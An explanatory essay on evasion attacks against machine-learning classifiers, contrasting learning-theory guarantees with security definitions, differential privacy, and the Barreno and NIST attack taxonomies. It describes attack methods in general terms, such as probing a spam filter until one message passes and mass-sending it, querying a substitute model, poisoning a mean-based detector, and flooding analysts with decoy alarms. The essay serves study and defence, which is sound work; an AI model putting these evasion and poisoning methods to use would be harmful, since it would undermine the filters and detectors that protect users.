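# Evasion attacks and the missing definition of security for machine learning

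## What evasion is, and what learning theory and security each promise

An evasion attack is an input that someone has made or altered so that a trained machine-learning model gives the wrong answer. The attack does not change the model. For example, a spammer might reword an advertisement until the mail filter passes it, or a malware author might rearrange a program until the scanner labels it harmless. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) describes pirates who crop or re-film a pay-per-view boxing match so that the copyright detector no longer recognises it. Researchers often call such inputs adversarial examples, especially in work on image recognition.

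Poisoning, unlike evasion, changes the model itself by corrupting the data from which it learns. *SoK* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016), a survey of the field, gives the example of a detector that flags network traffic too far from the average of recent traffic. An attacker who keeps feeding it slightly odd traffic can shift that average towards the intended attack. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) had already separated attacks on training, which it called "causative", from attacks on the finished model, which it called "exploratory". *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, also lists evasion and poisoning separately. The distinction is less clear when a filter keeps learning from the mail it receives, because one message can both evade the filter and poison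 its later training.

Learning theory and computer security both bear on evasion. Learning theory bounds a model's average error on data like the training data. Computer security concerns whether a stated policy holds against a stated attacker. The two fields use different terms and assign probabilities to different things.

### Learning: a bound on average error

A classifier is a function h that takes an input x and returns a label from a short list. For a mail filter, the labels are "spam" and "legitimate". The filter works on a list of numbers computed from the message, called features, such as how often each word occurs. A false positive is a legitimate message labeled as spam, and a false negative is spam labeled as legitimate. Losing an important email is usually worse than seeing one more advertisement, so designers of spam filters give false positives more weight. A spammer evading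 the filter is trying to cause false negatives.

Training starts from n examples with known labels, (x₁, y₁) to (xₙ, yₙ), and a loss function ℓ, which is zero when the prediction is right and positive when it is wrong. The algorithm searches a family H of candidate functions for the one with the smallest average loss:

ĥ = the h in H that minimises (1/n) · Σ ℓ(h(xᵢ), yᵢ)

A small loss on the training examples does not by itself show that a classifier will work on new messages. As Barreno and colleagues point out, a lookup table that stores every training message scores perfectly on those messages but cannot classify one it hasn't stored. To draw conclusions about future messages from past ones, learning theorists usually assume that examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). This means that every example, in training and in later use, comes from one fixed probability distribution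 D, and no draw depends on any other.

Under that assumption it is possible to prove something. Leslie Valiant introduced the standard form of the guarantee in 1984, under what is now the name "probably approximately correct", or PAC, learning. Write err(h, D) for the probability that h mislabels a random draw from D. The user picks an accuracy ε and a confidence δ, and a PAC learning algorithm, given enough examples, returns an h with

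Pr[ err(h, D) ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ

The outer probability is over the random draw of the training sample. With probability at most δ, the sample is unrepresentative and the error has no guaranteed bound; otherwise the error is at most ε. This form suits problems where some function in H is perfect. For other problems, Papernot and colleagues give a version that bounds the gap between the learned function's expected loss and that of the best function in H.

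The simplest proof shows what the i.i.d. assumption does. Suppose H is finite, one rule in it is perfect, and the algorithm returns any rule that fits all n training examples. A rule with true error above ε fits one random example with probability below 1 − ε, and fits n independent examples with probability below (1 − ε)ⁿ. The chance that any such rule fits all n examples is therefore at most |H| · (1 − ε)ⁿ, where |H| is the number of rules. This is at most δ when n is at least (1/ε) · (ln |H| + ln(1/δ)). With about a million candidate rules, ε = 1% and δ = 5%, about 1,700 examples are enough. The proof can multiply the probabilities because the examples are independent, and the error bound from training still applies in use because the examples there come from the same distribution.

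The guarantee holds for every distribution D, but it doesn't protect against the worst case. Kearns and Li remark in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (1993) that the error is always measured on the distribution that supplied the training examples, so a learner can ignore very rare inputs. An attacker can send even inputs that have probability zero under D, and Papernot and colleagues point out that a classifier can be wrong on a great many of these and still have 100% accuracy.

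Learning theorists did not overlook malice altogether. Kearns and Li's own subject was a learner with an enemy. In their model each training example is bad with probability β, and an adversary with unlimited computing power, who knows the correct rule and the internal state of the algorithm, chooses what to put in its place. They proved that, for all but trivial families of rules, no algorithm can guarantee error below ε unless

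β < ε / (1 + ε)

so a user who wants 90% accuracy can tolerate corruption of at most about 9% of the examples. The proof takes two candidate rules that disagree about two rare inputs. Whichever rule is correct, the adversary slips in the examples that the other rule would have produced. When β reaches ε / (1 + ε), the corrupted data look exactly alike in both cases, and the learner can only guess.

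This theorem is about poisoning. The adversary acts only during training, and Kearns and Li evaluate the learned rule on clean draws from the original distributions. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) also studies poisoning. It compares an adversary who corrupts a random subset of the training examples with one who also chooses which examples to corrupt.

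### Security: a policy that holds against an attacker

Security begins with a policy, a statement of who may do what. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, whose principles are still in use, gives the example of an airline booking system. A reservation agent may make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names the agent can supply. A boarding agent may also print the passenger list for certain flights. The mechanism is whatever enforces the policy, such as passwords, lists of authorised users or a locked machine room. The threat model describes what the attacker wants, knows and can change, and what resources the attacker has. All three need stating, because a lock that keeps strangers out does not stop a dishonest employee, and Saltzer and Schroeder warn that the intruder may be an otherwise legitimate user.

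They sort violations into unauthorised release of information, unauthorised modification, and unauthorised denial of use. The matching objectives are now called confidentiality (secrets stay secret), integrity (nobody tampers with what the system holds or does) and availability (authorised people can use the system when they need it). For a learning system, Papernot and colleagues apply confidentiality to the model and its training data, integrity to its outputs, and availability to access to usable outputs. NIST's taxonomy puts evasion under integrity, although a classifier's two kinds of error do not map onto the objectives so simply.

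Saltzer and Schroeder call the goal of preventing all unauthorised use "a negative kind of requirement". To prove that a system meets it, one must show that the system withstands every possible threat. This is much harder to measure than average error. We can get a good estimate of how often a filter errs on ordinary mail by testing it on a few thousand random messages, but even after thousands of attacks have failed, the next one may succeed.

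Two of their principles are important for classifiers. One is open design: a mechanism should stay secure when everyone knows how it works, and should depend only on a small secret, such as a key, that is easy to guard and to change. Outsiders can then examine the design. Barreno and colleagues accordingly assume that the attacker knows the learning algorithm. Hiding the trained model as well adds little protection, and *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (Papernot, 2018) gives two reasons. An insider may leak the model, or someone may extract it from a device that runs it. Failing that, an attacker can query the model, train a substitute on its answers and look for inputs that fool the substitute. These often also fool the original, because different models often make the same mistakes.

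The other principle is the work factor, the effort needed to defeat a mechanism compared with the attacker's resources. There are 26⁴ = 456,976 four-letter passwords. Somebody typing one every ten seconds would need about 53 days to try them all, while a computer that tries a million a second needs less than half a second, so the password is adequate only against the typist. Saltzer and Schroeder thought the principle applied imperfectly to computers, because attackers often get in through an unforeseen flaw, and nobody can say in advance how long finding one will take. The same problem applies to classifiers. Papernot adds that early research on evasion accounted for the attacker's effort but most later work did not, probably because interest had moved to images, which anyone can alter almost instantly.

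Cryptographers combine the objective and the threat model in a single definition, the security game. For encryption, a standard version runs as follows.

1. A challenger picks a secret key at random. The attacker knows the encryption algorithm but not the key.
2. The attacker may ask for the encryption of any messages, at any point in the game.
3. The attacker submits two messages of equal length. The challenger flips a fair coin, encrypts one of the two accordingly, and hands back the result.
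4. The attacker guesses which message it was, and wins if the guess is right.

An attacker who guesses at random wins half the time, so the scheme is secure if no attacker within a stated limit on computation wins with probability more than negligibly above 1/2. Any scheme that always encrypts the same message in the same way fails this definition, because the attacker can ask for the encryption of the first message and compare it with the ciphertext they were given. The two messages must have equal length because the definition does not require encryption to hide length.

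In this game the randomness comes largely from the defender, who draws the key and flips the coin, while the attacker chooses the messages that are hardest for the defender. The PAC guarantee assumes that the messages themselves are random, so making ε smaller does not turn it into a guarantee against an attacker who chooses them.

Gilmer and colleagues ask for similar rules in research on evasion. The rules should specify whether the attacker needs one particular error or any error, what the attacker knows, which inputs the attacker may submit, who moves first, and whether the game repeats. In their account, a spammer may send anything that still delivers the advertisement, is satisfied with any false negative, and plays every day. Of these rules, the order of moves matters most for learning theory. If the attacker must commit to a method first, that method defines a distribution that the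 defender can sample and train on. If the attacker moves after seeing how the filter behaves, there is no fixed distribution to learn.

### One missed message, sent a million times

Suppose a defender asks for a spam filter with ε = 1%, and training produces one that misses 1% of natural spam, meaning the spam that arrives when nobody is studying this particular filter. A spammer opens an account with the same mail provider and sends it ordinary spam, one message at a time, to see what reaches the inbox. If the filter misses a fraction r of spam, the spammer needs an average of 1/r tries to get a message through, here 100. With 459 tries, the spammer has a 99% chance of at least one success. The spammer then sends the successful message to a million people. Because the filter applies a fixed rule, it treats every copy the same way, and all million reach inboxes. Of a million pieces of natural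 spam, about 10,000 would have.

The PAC guarantee still holds. It bounds err(h, D), where D is the distribution of natural mail, and the filter still misses 1% of natural spam. The spammer's mail comes from a different distribution, which puts all its weight on a single message, and the filter's error there is 100%. The spammer's messages also aren't independent, since the spammer sends each copy because an earlier one got through. This mail violates the theorem's premises, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. The filter has nevertheless failed as a security mechanism. Any reasonable policy for it would limit the spam that reaches users, and the work factor for violating that policy was about a hundred emails.

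Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack, and it involves no clever alteration of anything. Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, works out what it does to the error rate. If the attacker can send m messages in all, the error rate under attack is about

(m − 1/r) / m

which approaches 100% as m grows, for any r above zero. Better training helps surprisingly little. Cutting the miss rate from 1% to 0.1% costs the spammer another 900 messages on average. To keep the error rate under attack down to 5% over a million messages, the filter would have to miss only about one piece of natural spam in a million.

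Gilmer and colleagues think we should assume that a lower error rate makes a classifier more secure. They also think that a defence which raises ordinary error makes a system less safe. Goodfellow, a co-author, dissents in the same paper, arguing that what matters is how easily an attacker can find and repeat an error, and that the number of errors is mostly irrelevant. Goodfellow's argument seems stronger for the spam example, though a lower error rate does at least make the attacker search longer.

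A real mail provider would probably notice a million identical messages and block them, but this requires a separate mechanism that remembers past messages, which the PAC guarantee does not cover. The spammer could respond by varying the copies. Goodfellow favours defences of this general kind, in which the model keeps changing after deployment. He also shows that making a fixed classifier answer at random is not enough, because the attacker can look for an input that it misclassifies more than half the time and send that input repeatedly.

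How much evasion matters depends on the threat model. Goodfellow contrasts two cases. In the first, face recognition controls a guarded door. Someone who tries one pair of patterned glasses after another risks arrest at each attempt, so a low error rate deters attackers, unless they buy a copy of the system and test the glasses at home. In the second, a system detects faked images. Attackers can upload candidates from anonymous accounts all day, and they need only one to pass.

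## Why privacy has a standard definition and resistance to evasion has none

Privacy is the one part of machine-learning security with a widely accepted definition. *Security Risks of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems*, the National Academies' account of a workshop panel, reports Papernot as saying that everyone has their own idea of what privacy means, but security researchers have converged on differential privacy. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith proposed in 2006, limits how much anyone can learn about a person from that person's record in a dataset.

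### Differential privacy in numbers

Let M be an algorithm that takes a dataset and publishes something about it, such as a count or a trained model, with some randomness in the result. Call two datasets neighbours if they differ in one person's record. As Papernot states the definition, M is differentially private if every pair of neighbours d and d′ and every set S of possible outputs satisfy

Pr[M(d) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(d′) ∈ S]

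A smaller ε means stronger privacy. At ε = 0, the output cannot depend on the data. At ε = 0.1, changing one record changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most about 1.1.

Randomised response, a survey technique from the 1960s, meets the definition. Suppose a researcher asks 1,000 employees whether they have ever stolen from work. Each employee flips a coin in private. If it lands heads, they answer truthfully. If it lands tails, they flip again and answer yes for heads and no for tails. An employee who has stolen says yes with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, and one who hasn't says yes with probability 1/4. These probabilities differ by a factor of 3, as do the probabilities of answering no, so ε = ln 3, or about 1.1.

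The researcher can still estimate how many employees have stolen. If the share who have is p, the expected share of yeses is 1/4 + p/2, so with 350 yeses the researcher would estimate p at 20%. The standard error is about 3 percentage points, compared with 1.3 if everyone had told the truth. Protecting privacy makes the estimate less accurate, by an amount the researcher can calculate.

Suppose a manager obtains the answer sheets and sees a yes from Ann, whom the manager thought 10% likely to have stolen. The odds go from 1:9 to 3:9, or a probability of 25%. Whatever the manager believed before, Ann's answer can change the odds by a factor of at most 3. Knowing the truth about the other 999 employees, or having a bigger computer, would not raise that limit, because Ann's coin tosses depend on neither. The manager may still learn about Ann from the survey as a whole. If it shows that most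 of her department steals, she will look more suspicious, but that would be true even if she had refused to take part.

The inequality covers every pair of neighbouring datasets, so it requires no assumption about the data's distribution. Its probabilities come only from the algorithm's own random choices, which the defender controls, much as in the encryption game. It assumes nothing about what attackers know or can compute, so it also holds against attacks that nobody has invented yet. It compares M's behaviour on d with its behaviour on d′ and doesn't depend on a correct answer, so anyone can check that randomised response is private without knowing who stole anything.

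The guarantee also holds for anything later computed from the published output. Let f be any such computation. Then f(M(d)) falls in a set T exactly when M(d) falls in the set of outputs that f sends into T, and the inequality already holds for that set. If f is random, the same argument applies to each outcome of its random choices.

Guarantees for several releases add up. If the researcher surveys the same people twice, with fresh coins, someone who has stolen says yes both times with probability 9/16, and someone who hasn't with probability 1/16. The factor is now 9, so ε has doubled. In general, two releases with ε₁ and ε₂ together have an ε of at most ε₁ + ε₂, so an organisation can set a limit on the total and stop when it reaches it. Papernot describes a tool, the moments accountant, that tracks the total while a model is trained.

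Privacy can even improve accuracy. In PATE, a training method that Papernot helped to develop, designers split the sensitive records into separate parts, train a model on each part, and let the models vote on the label of a new input. They add noise to the vote counts before releasing the winning label. Each record is in only one part, so it can change at most one vote. Releasing a label only when nearly all the models agreed made the results more private and more accurate, because a label with broad support is more likely to be right and a single vote is unlikely to change it.

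By March 2025, NIST was calling differential privacy a relatively mature technology, with successful deployments at large technology companies and the US Census Bureau. Buyers still had no standard way to judge vendors' claims about it. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) is NIST's guidance on the subject. Users of the definition must still choose ε and decide what counts as one record.

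### The same kind of definition for evasion

To copy this for a classifier h, one could replace neighbouring datasets with neighbouring inputs. For an input x, let A(x) be the perturbation set, the altered versions that the attacker may submit. Then require, for every x and every x′ in A(x),

h(x′) = h(x)

A mail filter that labels everything legitimate meets this requirement perfectly, but it delivers all the spam, which is a security failure. By contrast, an algorithm that always publishes the number 7 is useless but perfectly private. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) raises the filter's problem for certificates, which are proofs that a classifier's output does not change within a stated distance of an input. A classifier that always gives the same answer is certified everywhere. An input that an attacker has already altered can also be certified, so a certificate is not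 evidence that the label is right.

Any useful filter must also break the rule somewhere, at least if A(x) includes changes of one word. If we turn a spam message into a legitimate one a word at a time, the label must flip at some step. The messages just before and after that step differ by one word but get different labels.

The definition therefore needs the correct answer, which differential privacy does without. Write y(x′) for the correct label of the altered input. A better attempt is:

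For every input x, an attacker whose resources are limited to B has probability at most δ of finding an x′ in A(x) with h(x′) ≠ y(x′).

Someone still has to supply A, y and B, decide whether "every input" is realistic, and work out what happens when the classifier is one part of a larger system.

Researchers who work on images usually define A(x) by allowing a small change to each pixel, such as 8 steps on a scale of 255. In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) regard resistance to such changes as necessary but not sufficient for robustness, and as useful for comparing methods. Papernot objects that such limits make sense only for images. In text, a spammer can replace most of the words in an advertisement and still sell the same pills, while inserting "not" can reverse the meaning of a message.

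Even for images, the choice of distance matters. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers, each scaled here to between 0 and 1. Suppose a certificate covers every change of Euclidean length up to 0.5. An attacker who shifts every number by 0.01, too little for most people to notice, makes a change of length 0.01 × √3072 ≈ 0.55, which the certificate does not cover. Cullen and colleagues prove this more generally for attackers who measure distance differently from the defender. Differential privacy avoids the problem because it measures distance by the number of records changed, whatever they contain.

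Small changes are attractive partly because they make the correct label y easy to determine. If nobody can see the difference between x and x′, both should have the same label. After a larger change, someone has to judge whether the label should stay the same. *Security of Machine Learning*, a report by Biggio, Carlini and colleagues on a 2022 seminar at Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany, includes a talk by Nedim Šrndić of Huawei on this difficulty. A program is malware if it intentionally does harm in order to take advantage of its host. A scanner examines only the file, and nobody can reliably work out a program's whole behaviour from its file. Running the program in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, isn't reliable either, because malware can behave harmlessly there and do its damage elsewhere.

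For language models, even the people who judge the outputs are unsure what counts as a successful attack. Testers interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) described answers that were only partly harmful, and models that first refused a request and later complied. Learning theorists have proposed several formal definitions of the correct label y, but these can give different answers for the same altered input.

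Differential privacy holds for every dataset. A guarantee against evasion for every input x would require a classifier that makes essentially no mistakes on ordinary inputs, because an attacker can always leave x unaltered. Nobody has such a classifier for spam. The alternative is to draw x at random from the distribution D and bound the probability that an attacker can find a harmful alteration of it. This goal is more realistic, but it again assumes that inputs are drawn from D, which was false in the spam example because the spammer chose which message to send.

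The budget B has no agreed unit. Biggio and colleagues report that a working group at the 2022 seminar, which included Laskov and Carlini, tried to find one. The group considered the number of queries to the model, the attacker's computing costs and the attacker's knowledge of the model. If the provider bans suspicious accounts, the attacker must also keep opening new ones, and the defender's task becomes detecting fake accounts.

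The effort an attack takes also depends on the attacker's goal. Someone who wants to upload a particular film has to get that film past the copyright filter, so the typical effort matters. Someone who wants to post any nude image at all can pick whichever is easiest. The group concluded that no measure suits every case, though the average or median number of queries would be useful in most. Differential privacy needs no B because it holds against attackers with unlimited resources. A classifier cannot offer that guarantee if it makes errors on inputs available to the attacker.

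There is also no rule for combining the guarantees of separate classifiers, as ε₁ + ε₂ does for differential privacy. Suppose a mail provider runs two filters, each of which misses 1% of natural spam. If their errors were independent, both would miss only one spam message in 10,000. If they make the same errors, the second filter adds nothing, and an attacker will look for the errors they share.

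The order of a system's parts also matters. A guarantee that the label stays constant still holds after any later step that uses only the label, for the same reason that differential privacy still holds after post-processing. But a step before the classifier, such as a program that converts images or unpacks attachments, can turn a small change into a large one that the guarantee may not cover. Cullen and colleagues list as an open question how an organisation's other safeguards, from fixed rules to human operators, should use a certificate.

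### Learning a task that nobody can write down

The correct label seems the hardest of these blanks to fill, because people turn to machine learning when they can't write down a rule for the correct answer. A programmer who could specify exactly which messages are spam, in terms a computer could check, would use that rule as the filter. The organisers of a 2012 Dagstuhl workshop, *Machine Learning Methods for Computer Security*, listed among the advantages of machine learning for security that it copes with tasks "too complex for hand-crafted solutions". Papernot makes a related point about inputs. It is easy to define all possible images as grids of pixel values, but nobody knows how to describe the small part of that set made up of natural images. Finding that part is one of the reasons for training a model.

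The argument has a gap, because a specification doesn't have to work as a filter. "Spam is whatever the recipient would call spam" is a reasonable specification, and a mail provider can check it for a few hundred messages by asking people, but not for every message in A(x). Šrndić's definition of malware is also fairly clear, but applying it requires knowing what a program will do and what its author intended. In these cases, defenders lack a specification that they can apply to altered inputs efficiently enough to prove something about all of them.

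Papernot was nevertheless hopeful in 2018. He wrote that cryptography made a lot of progress once researchers had defined the security game, and that formal analysis and proofs strengthened version 1.3 of TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic. Cryptographic systems suit this approach because they are mostly mathematical. Much of machine learning is too, so he asked whether formal security goals might be easier to set for it than for ordinary software. But he cautioned that there are no precise bounds linking performance in training to performance in use.

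The missing correct label, y, looks like a more serious obstacle. A classifier is fully specified mathematically, but the definition has to compare its output with a judgment about what counts as spam or malware, and that judgment has no mathematical specification. In the encryption game, the challenger knows the right answer because it flips the coin that determines it.

Papernot poses three questions for anyone who wants a framework for security like the one for privacy:

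- Should the guarantee concern the training data, the learning algorithm or both? Differential privacy is a property of the algorithm alone, but robust learning is probably harder on some datasets than on others, for example where no linear boundary separates the classes.
- Should one framework cover both poisoning and evasion? Researchers could then study how a defence against evasion affects resistance to poisoning, which they had hardly explored.
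- How can the formalism apply to every domain? Limits on pixel changes cannot.

### From 2012 to 2026

Researchers had noticed the missing definition well before 2018. According to Dagstuhl, participants in the 2012 workshop identified "the need for a proper characterization of a security objective for learning". In the manifesto that followed, *Machine Learning Methods for Computer Security*, Joseph, Laskov and colleagues (2013) found little research on learning methods with provable robustness and called for new formal approaches. Laskov also helped to organise the 2022 seminar, whose agenda still included the question of whether anyone could formalise adversarial robustness. Biggio and colleagues wrote that "no comprehensive theory and design methodology is currently known", and that most defences were heuristics without formal guarantees.

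Certificates for small changes to images are progress since 2012, but statements from 2025 and 2026 describe much the same gap. NIST (2025) notes that many cryptographic algorithms come with security proofs, while the widely used learning algorithms have no comparable ones. It calls the design of defences "an inherently ad hoc and fallible process". Most encryption in everyday use depends on unproven assumptions about what computers cannot do quickly, but cryptographers can state those assumptions and prove what follows from them. NIST adds that papers on defences routinely report results that nobody can compare, because they start from different assumptions and the field lacks reliable benchmarks.

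Rando and colleagues consider defense against even small pixel changes largely unsolved after a decade of work. They argue that the move to language models has made the problem harder, because "harmful output" is more difficult to define than a wrong label and almost any input may count as an attack.

*Landseer* (2026), which studies several kinds of defence side by side, uses differential privacy for privacy, but for evasion it measures the percentage of adversarial examples in a test set that the model classifies correctly. That percentage depends on the attack that produced the test set, and a stronger attack would lower it.

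### Whether to expect a single definition

The lack of a standard definition may be partly unavoidable, because security is always relative to a policy, and policies differ. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) notes that what counts as harm, and how an attacker causes it, depends on the domain and the attacker. NIST declines to recommend an acceptable level of risk for a similar reason. At the workshop described in the National Academies account, Papernot quoted the computer scientist Butler Lampson, who described practical security as a balance between the cost of protection and the risk of loss. A bank and a photo-sharing site will strike that balance differently. Bo Li, who studies attacks on road signs, suggested at the same workshop that the true solution might be defences for particular tasks. On this view, a universal definition would be either too vague to prove anything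 about or wrong for most systems. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) similarly warns researchers against focusing too heavily on any one simplification, although it asks for broader definitions of robustness.

The argument is right about the contents of a policy, but privacy and cryptography depend on choices too. Encryption and digital signatures have different security games, and a hospital that uses differential privacy must decide whether a record means a patient or a visit. In both fields, users can make these choices within a common form of statement, and a proof covers every case the statement includes.

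The difficulty with evasion remains even after someone has set the policy. A company may decide that its scanner must block any program that would encrypt customers' files and demand a ransom. Its engineers still have no reliable way to label every altered program, so they can't prove that the scanner classifies them all correctly.

Rando and colleagues propose that a paper demonstrating a real vulnerability can leave "harm" imprecise if the danger is clear and immediate, but that a paper aiming at scientific understanding should study a small, formally defined problem on which researchers can measure progress. They argue that a field that cannot solve carefully limited problems has little hope of solving broader ones. This is their answer to the objection that the vague problems are the real ones and that researchers have finally begun to tackle them.

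## Evasion as a loss of integrity or availability

One way to start defining security for machine learning is to work out which of computer security's existing objectives an evasion attack violates. Barreno and colleagues tried this in 2006, with a network intrusion detector as their running example. The detector is a program that watches traffic and labels each event as normal or as an intrusion. They used the word "attack" only for attempts on the detector itself. An intrusion targets the computers behind the detector, so if the detector misses one by chance, nobody has attacked the detector, though the damage may be just as bad.

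### The taxonomy on an intrusion detector

Barreno and colleagues classify attacks along three axes. The first, influence, separates causative attacks, which alter training, from exploratory attacks, which target the finished detector. The second, specificity, ranges from attackers who need one particular intrusion to get through to attackers who will take any. The third is the type of security violation, where a detector loses integrity if it labels intrusions as normal and loses availability if it produces so many false positives and false negatives that nobody can use it.

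The table gives the attacker's task for each combination.

| | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Causative, targeted | Get the detector to permit a specific intrusion | Cause enough errors to make the system unusable for one person or service |
| Causative, indiscriminate | Get the detector to permit at least one intrusion | Cause enough errors to make the detector unusable |
| Exploratory, targeted | Find a permitted intrusion among a small set of possibilities | Find a set of events that the detector mislabels |
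| Exploratory, indiscriminate | Find any permitted intrusion | (no separate entry) |

Evasion attacks are exploratory. Someone who rewrites a particular piece of attack code until the detector passes it is making a targeted attack on integrity. The spammer who sent about a hundred ordinary advertisements to find one that the filter missed was making an indiscriminate attack on integrity. The known attacks on deployed spam filters tended to be exploratory attacks on integrity, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011).

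*The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) gives a longer version of the taxonomy and adds a game between defender and attacker. For exploratory attacks, the game runs as follows.

1. The defender chooses a learning algorithm H.
2. The attacker chooses a procedure A for producing test inputs.
3. Training examples X come from a fixed distribution, and the algorithm turns them into a classifier f = H(X).
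4. The attacker's procedure, which may use X and f, produces a new distribution A(X, f). The test inputs E come from that distribution.
5. The defender pays the total of C(x, f(x), y) over all inputs x in E, where y is the correct label and C is a cost function.

The i.i.d. assumption fails at step 4 because the test distribution depends on the classifier. In a causative attack, the attacker also influences the training distribution. The other two axes determine where C assigns high costs. An attack on integrity puts them on false negatives, an attack on availability puts them on false positives, and a targeted attack concentrates them on a few inputs.

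The encryption game has a winning condition, but this game produces a cost, so someone still has to decide how much cost a secure system may incur. The defender also needs correct labels for the attacker's inputs. Barreno and colleagues assume that the defender can get them, perhaps by sorting messages by hand or by watching what an input does to a test system.

The 2006 paper does contain a proof about the attacker's effort, but it concerns poisoning. The detector in the proof accepts any point within a distance R of the average of its training data and retrains on whatever it accepts, so an attacker can shift the average with points at the edge of the accepted region. If the detector starts with N training points, moving the average by D times R takes at least

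N · (e^D − 1)

malicious points. With N = 1,000, a shift of two radii takes about 6,400 points and a shift of three takes about 19,000. Barreno and colleagues prove nothing similar for evasion. One of their open problems is whether exploratory attacks all become trivial once the attacker has full knowledge of the system.

### Which errors violate which objective

In 2010 Barreno and colleagues tied the objectives more closely to the two kinds of error. The integrity goal is to stop attackers from reaching the system's assets, and false negatives violate it. The availability goal is to stop attackers from interfering with normal operation, and false positives tend to violate it because the filter turns away legitimate traffic. In their example, an unscrupulous merchant wants a filter to block a competitor's customers as intruders.

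This is easier to apply than the 2006 version because we can assign a single error to an objective without knowing how many other errors there were. But it depends on what "positive" means. For an intrusion detector, a positive is an intrusion, while for a face recognition system at a guarded door, it is a match. A false positive at the door lets a stranger in, so Papernot and colleagues treat it as a failure of integrity. We can avoid this ambiguity by referring instead to inputs that the system wrongly admits or refuses.

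Other cases are harder to repair, because availability can suffer even when the classifier makes no error. Barreno and colleagues point out that if an intrusion prevention system blocks every machine that sends it an intrusion, an attacker could get a legitimate machine blocked by sending intrusions that appear to come from it. The mistake is in the blocking rule, since the system correctly labeled the traffic as an intrusion.

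Their main example of an exploratory attack on availability has the same feature. A spammer sends a large campaign with the victim's address in the "From" line, and the victim's inbox fills with bounced messages, vacation notices and angry replies. These replies aren't spam, so a filter that delivers them has labelled them correctly. Barreno and colleagues write that exploratory attacks on availability through the learned component are uncommon. They suspect that an attacker who wants to cause denial of service but has no control over training has easier ways to do it.

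Wrongly admitting an input can harm confidentiality or availability instead of integrity. An intruder who gets past the detector may copy a company's customer records rather than alter them, or may shut down the server that holds them.

### A detector that is 99.9% accurate

False positives can also cause the failure that a detector exists to prevent. Stefan Axelsson pointed out in 1999 that because intrusions are rare, even a small false positive rate can produce far more false alarms than real ones.

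Suppose a company's network produces a million events a day, of which 20 are intrusions. The detector catches 95% of intrusions and raises a false alarm on only 0.1% of normal events. Each day it raises 19 real alarms and about 1,000 false ones. In general, if a fraction p of events are intrusions, t is the detection rate and f the false positive rate, the share of alarms that are real is

p · t / (p · t + (1 − p) · f)

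In this example, 1.9% of alarms are real. The detector labels 99.9% of events correctly, but a detector that never raised an alarm would label 99.998% correctly. For half the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about one in 53,000.

If each alarm takes five minutes to check, the company needs eleven analysts working eight-hour days. If it has only two, they can check 192 alarms a day, and if they take them in random order, they will find on average between three and four of the 20 intrusions. The detector missed only one of the others, and the rest succeed because nobody checked their alarms.

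An attacker can make this worse by sending harmless events that look like intrusions. With 9,000 of these decoys a day, the analysts face about 10,000 alarms and find roughly one intrusion every three days. Ranking the alarms by severity would help, at least until the attacker learned to imitate the severe ones.

Under the 2010 mapping this is an attack on availability, since every error the attacker causes is a false positive. But the attacker's purpose may be to get an intrusion through, and the intrusion does get through, although the detector labelled it correctly. The cost function in the 2010 game handles this badly because it adds up a separate cost for each input. It assigns some cost to the decoys and gives the intrusion the cost of a correct label, but the loss occurs because the whole day's traffic produces more alarms than two people can read. The 2006 definition, which describes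 a flood of errors that makes the system unusable, fits the example better.

Huang and colleagues describe a similar chain of events in their work on SpamBayes, an open-source spam filter. Their attack on training made the filter block legitimate mail. A user who loses enough of it is likely to turn the filter off, and will then see all the spam.

Vassilev and colleagues note in the NIST taxonomy that using machine learning to detect anomalies in security data requires very low false negative rates and low false positive rates. What counts as low depends on how many events the detector examines. For example, a false positive rate of 0.1% would be fine for a detector that examines a thousand events a day.

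### The same error in different systems

Much of the trouble comes from classifying an error as a loss of integrity or availability before knowing what the system will do with the label. Papernot gives the example of a software-defined network, in which a central program called the controller tells the switches where to send traffic. If the controller uses a learned model to detect intrusions, and nobody can guarantee the integrity of the model's answers, the availability of the controller and of the whole network may suffer.

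Either kind of error could have this effect. The model might label a stream of requests as normal when it is overloading the controller, so that the switches stop receiving instructions. Or it might label ordinary traffic as an intrusion, and the controller might respond by cutting off part of the network. If the same model made the same errors in a system that only writes a log for analysts to read later, a single false alarm would take up five minutes of an analyst's time, and the network would keep running.

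Papernot and colleagues go further and call availability "ill defined for a model in isolation". In their self-driving car example, an attacker who makes the car speed up by causing its vision model to misread a sign endangers the people inside, while one who makes the car stop on a highway denies the road to everyone behind it. In both cases the model has given a wrong answer about an image, and we cannot tell from the model alone who loses access to what.

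In the 2018 version of their survey, Papernot and colleagues write that a secure model is necessary but not sufficient for a secure environment. It is clearly not sufficient, but "necessary" seems too strong, because another part of the system may catch the model's errors. For example, a mail provider that blocks mass copies of a message can tolerate a filter that sometimes passes the first copy.

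The 2010 mapping is still a reasonable default for a common arrangement in which a filter protects something valuable from an attacker by blocking whatever it labels malicious. In other arrangements, the designer has to trace what happens after the classifier assigns a label.

### NIST's taxonomy and the EU AI Act

NIST's 2025 taxonomy keeps the classical objectives under slightly different names. For predictive systems, such as classifiers, Vassilev and colleagues list availability breakdown, integrity violation and privacy compromise, and draw them as three separate circles. An attacker violates integrity by forcing the system to perform against its intended objectives and give the predictions the attacker wants. An attacker violates availability by disrupting other people's timely and reliable access to the service.

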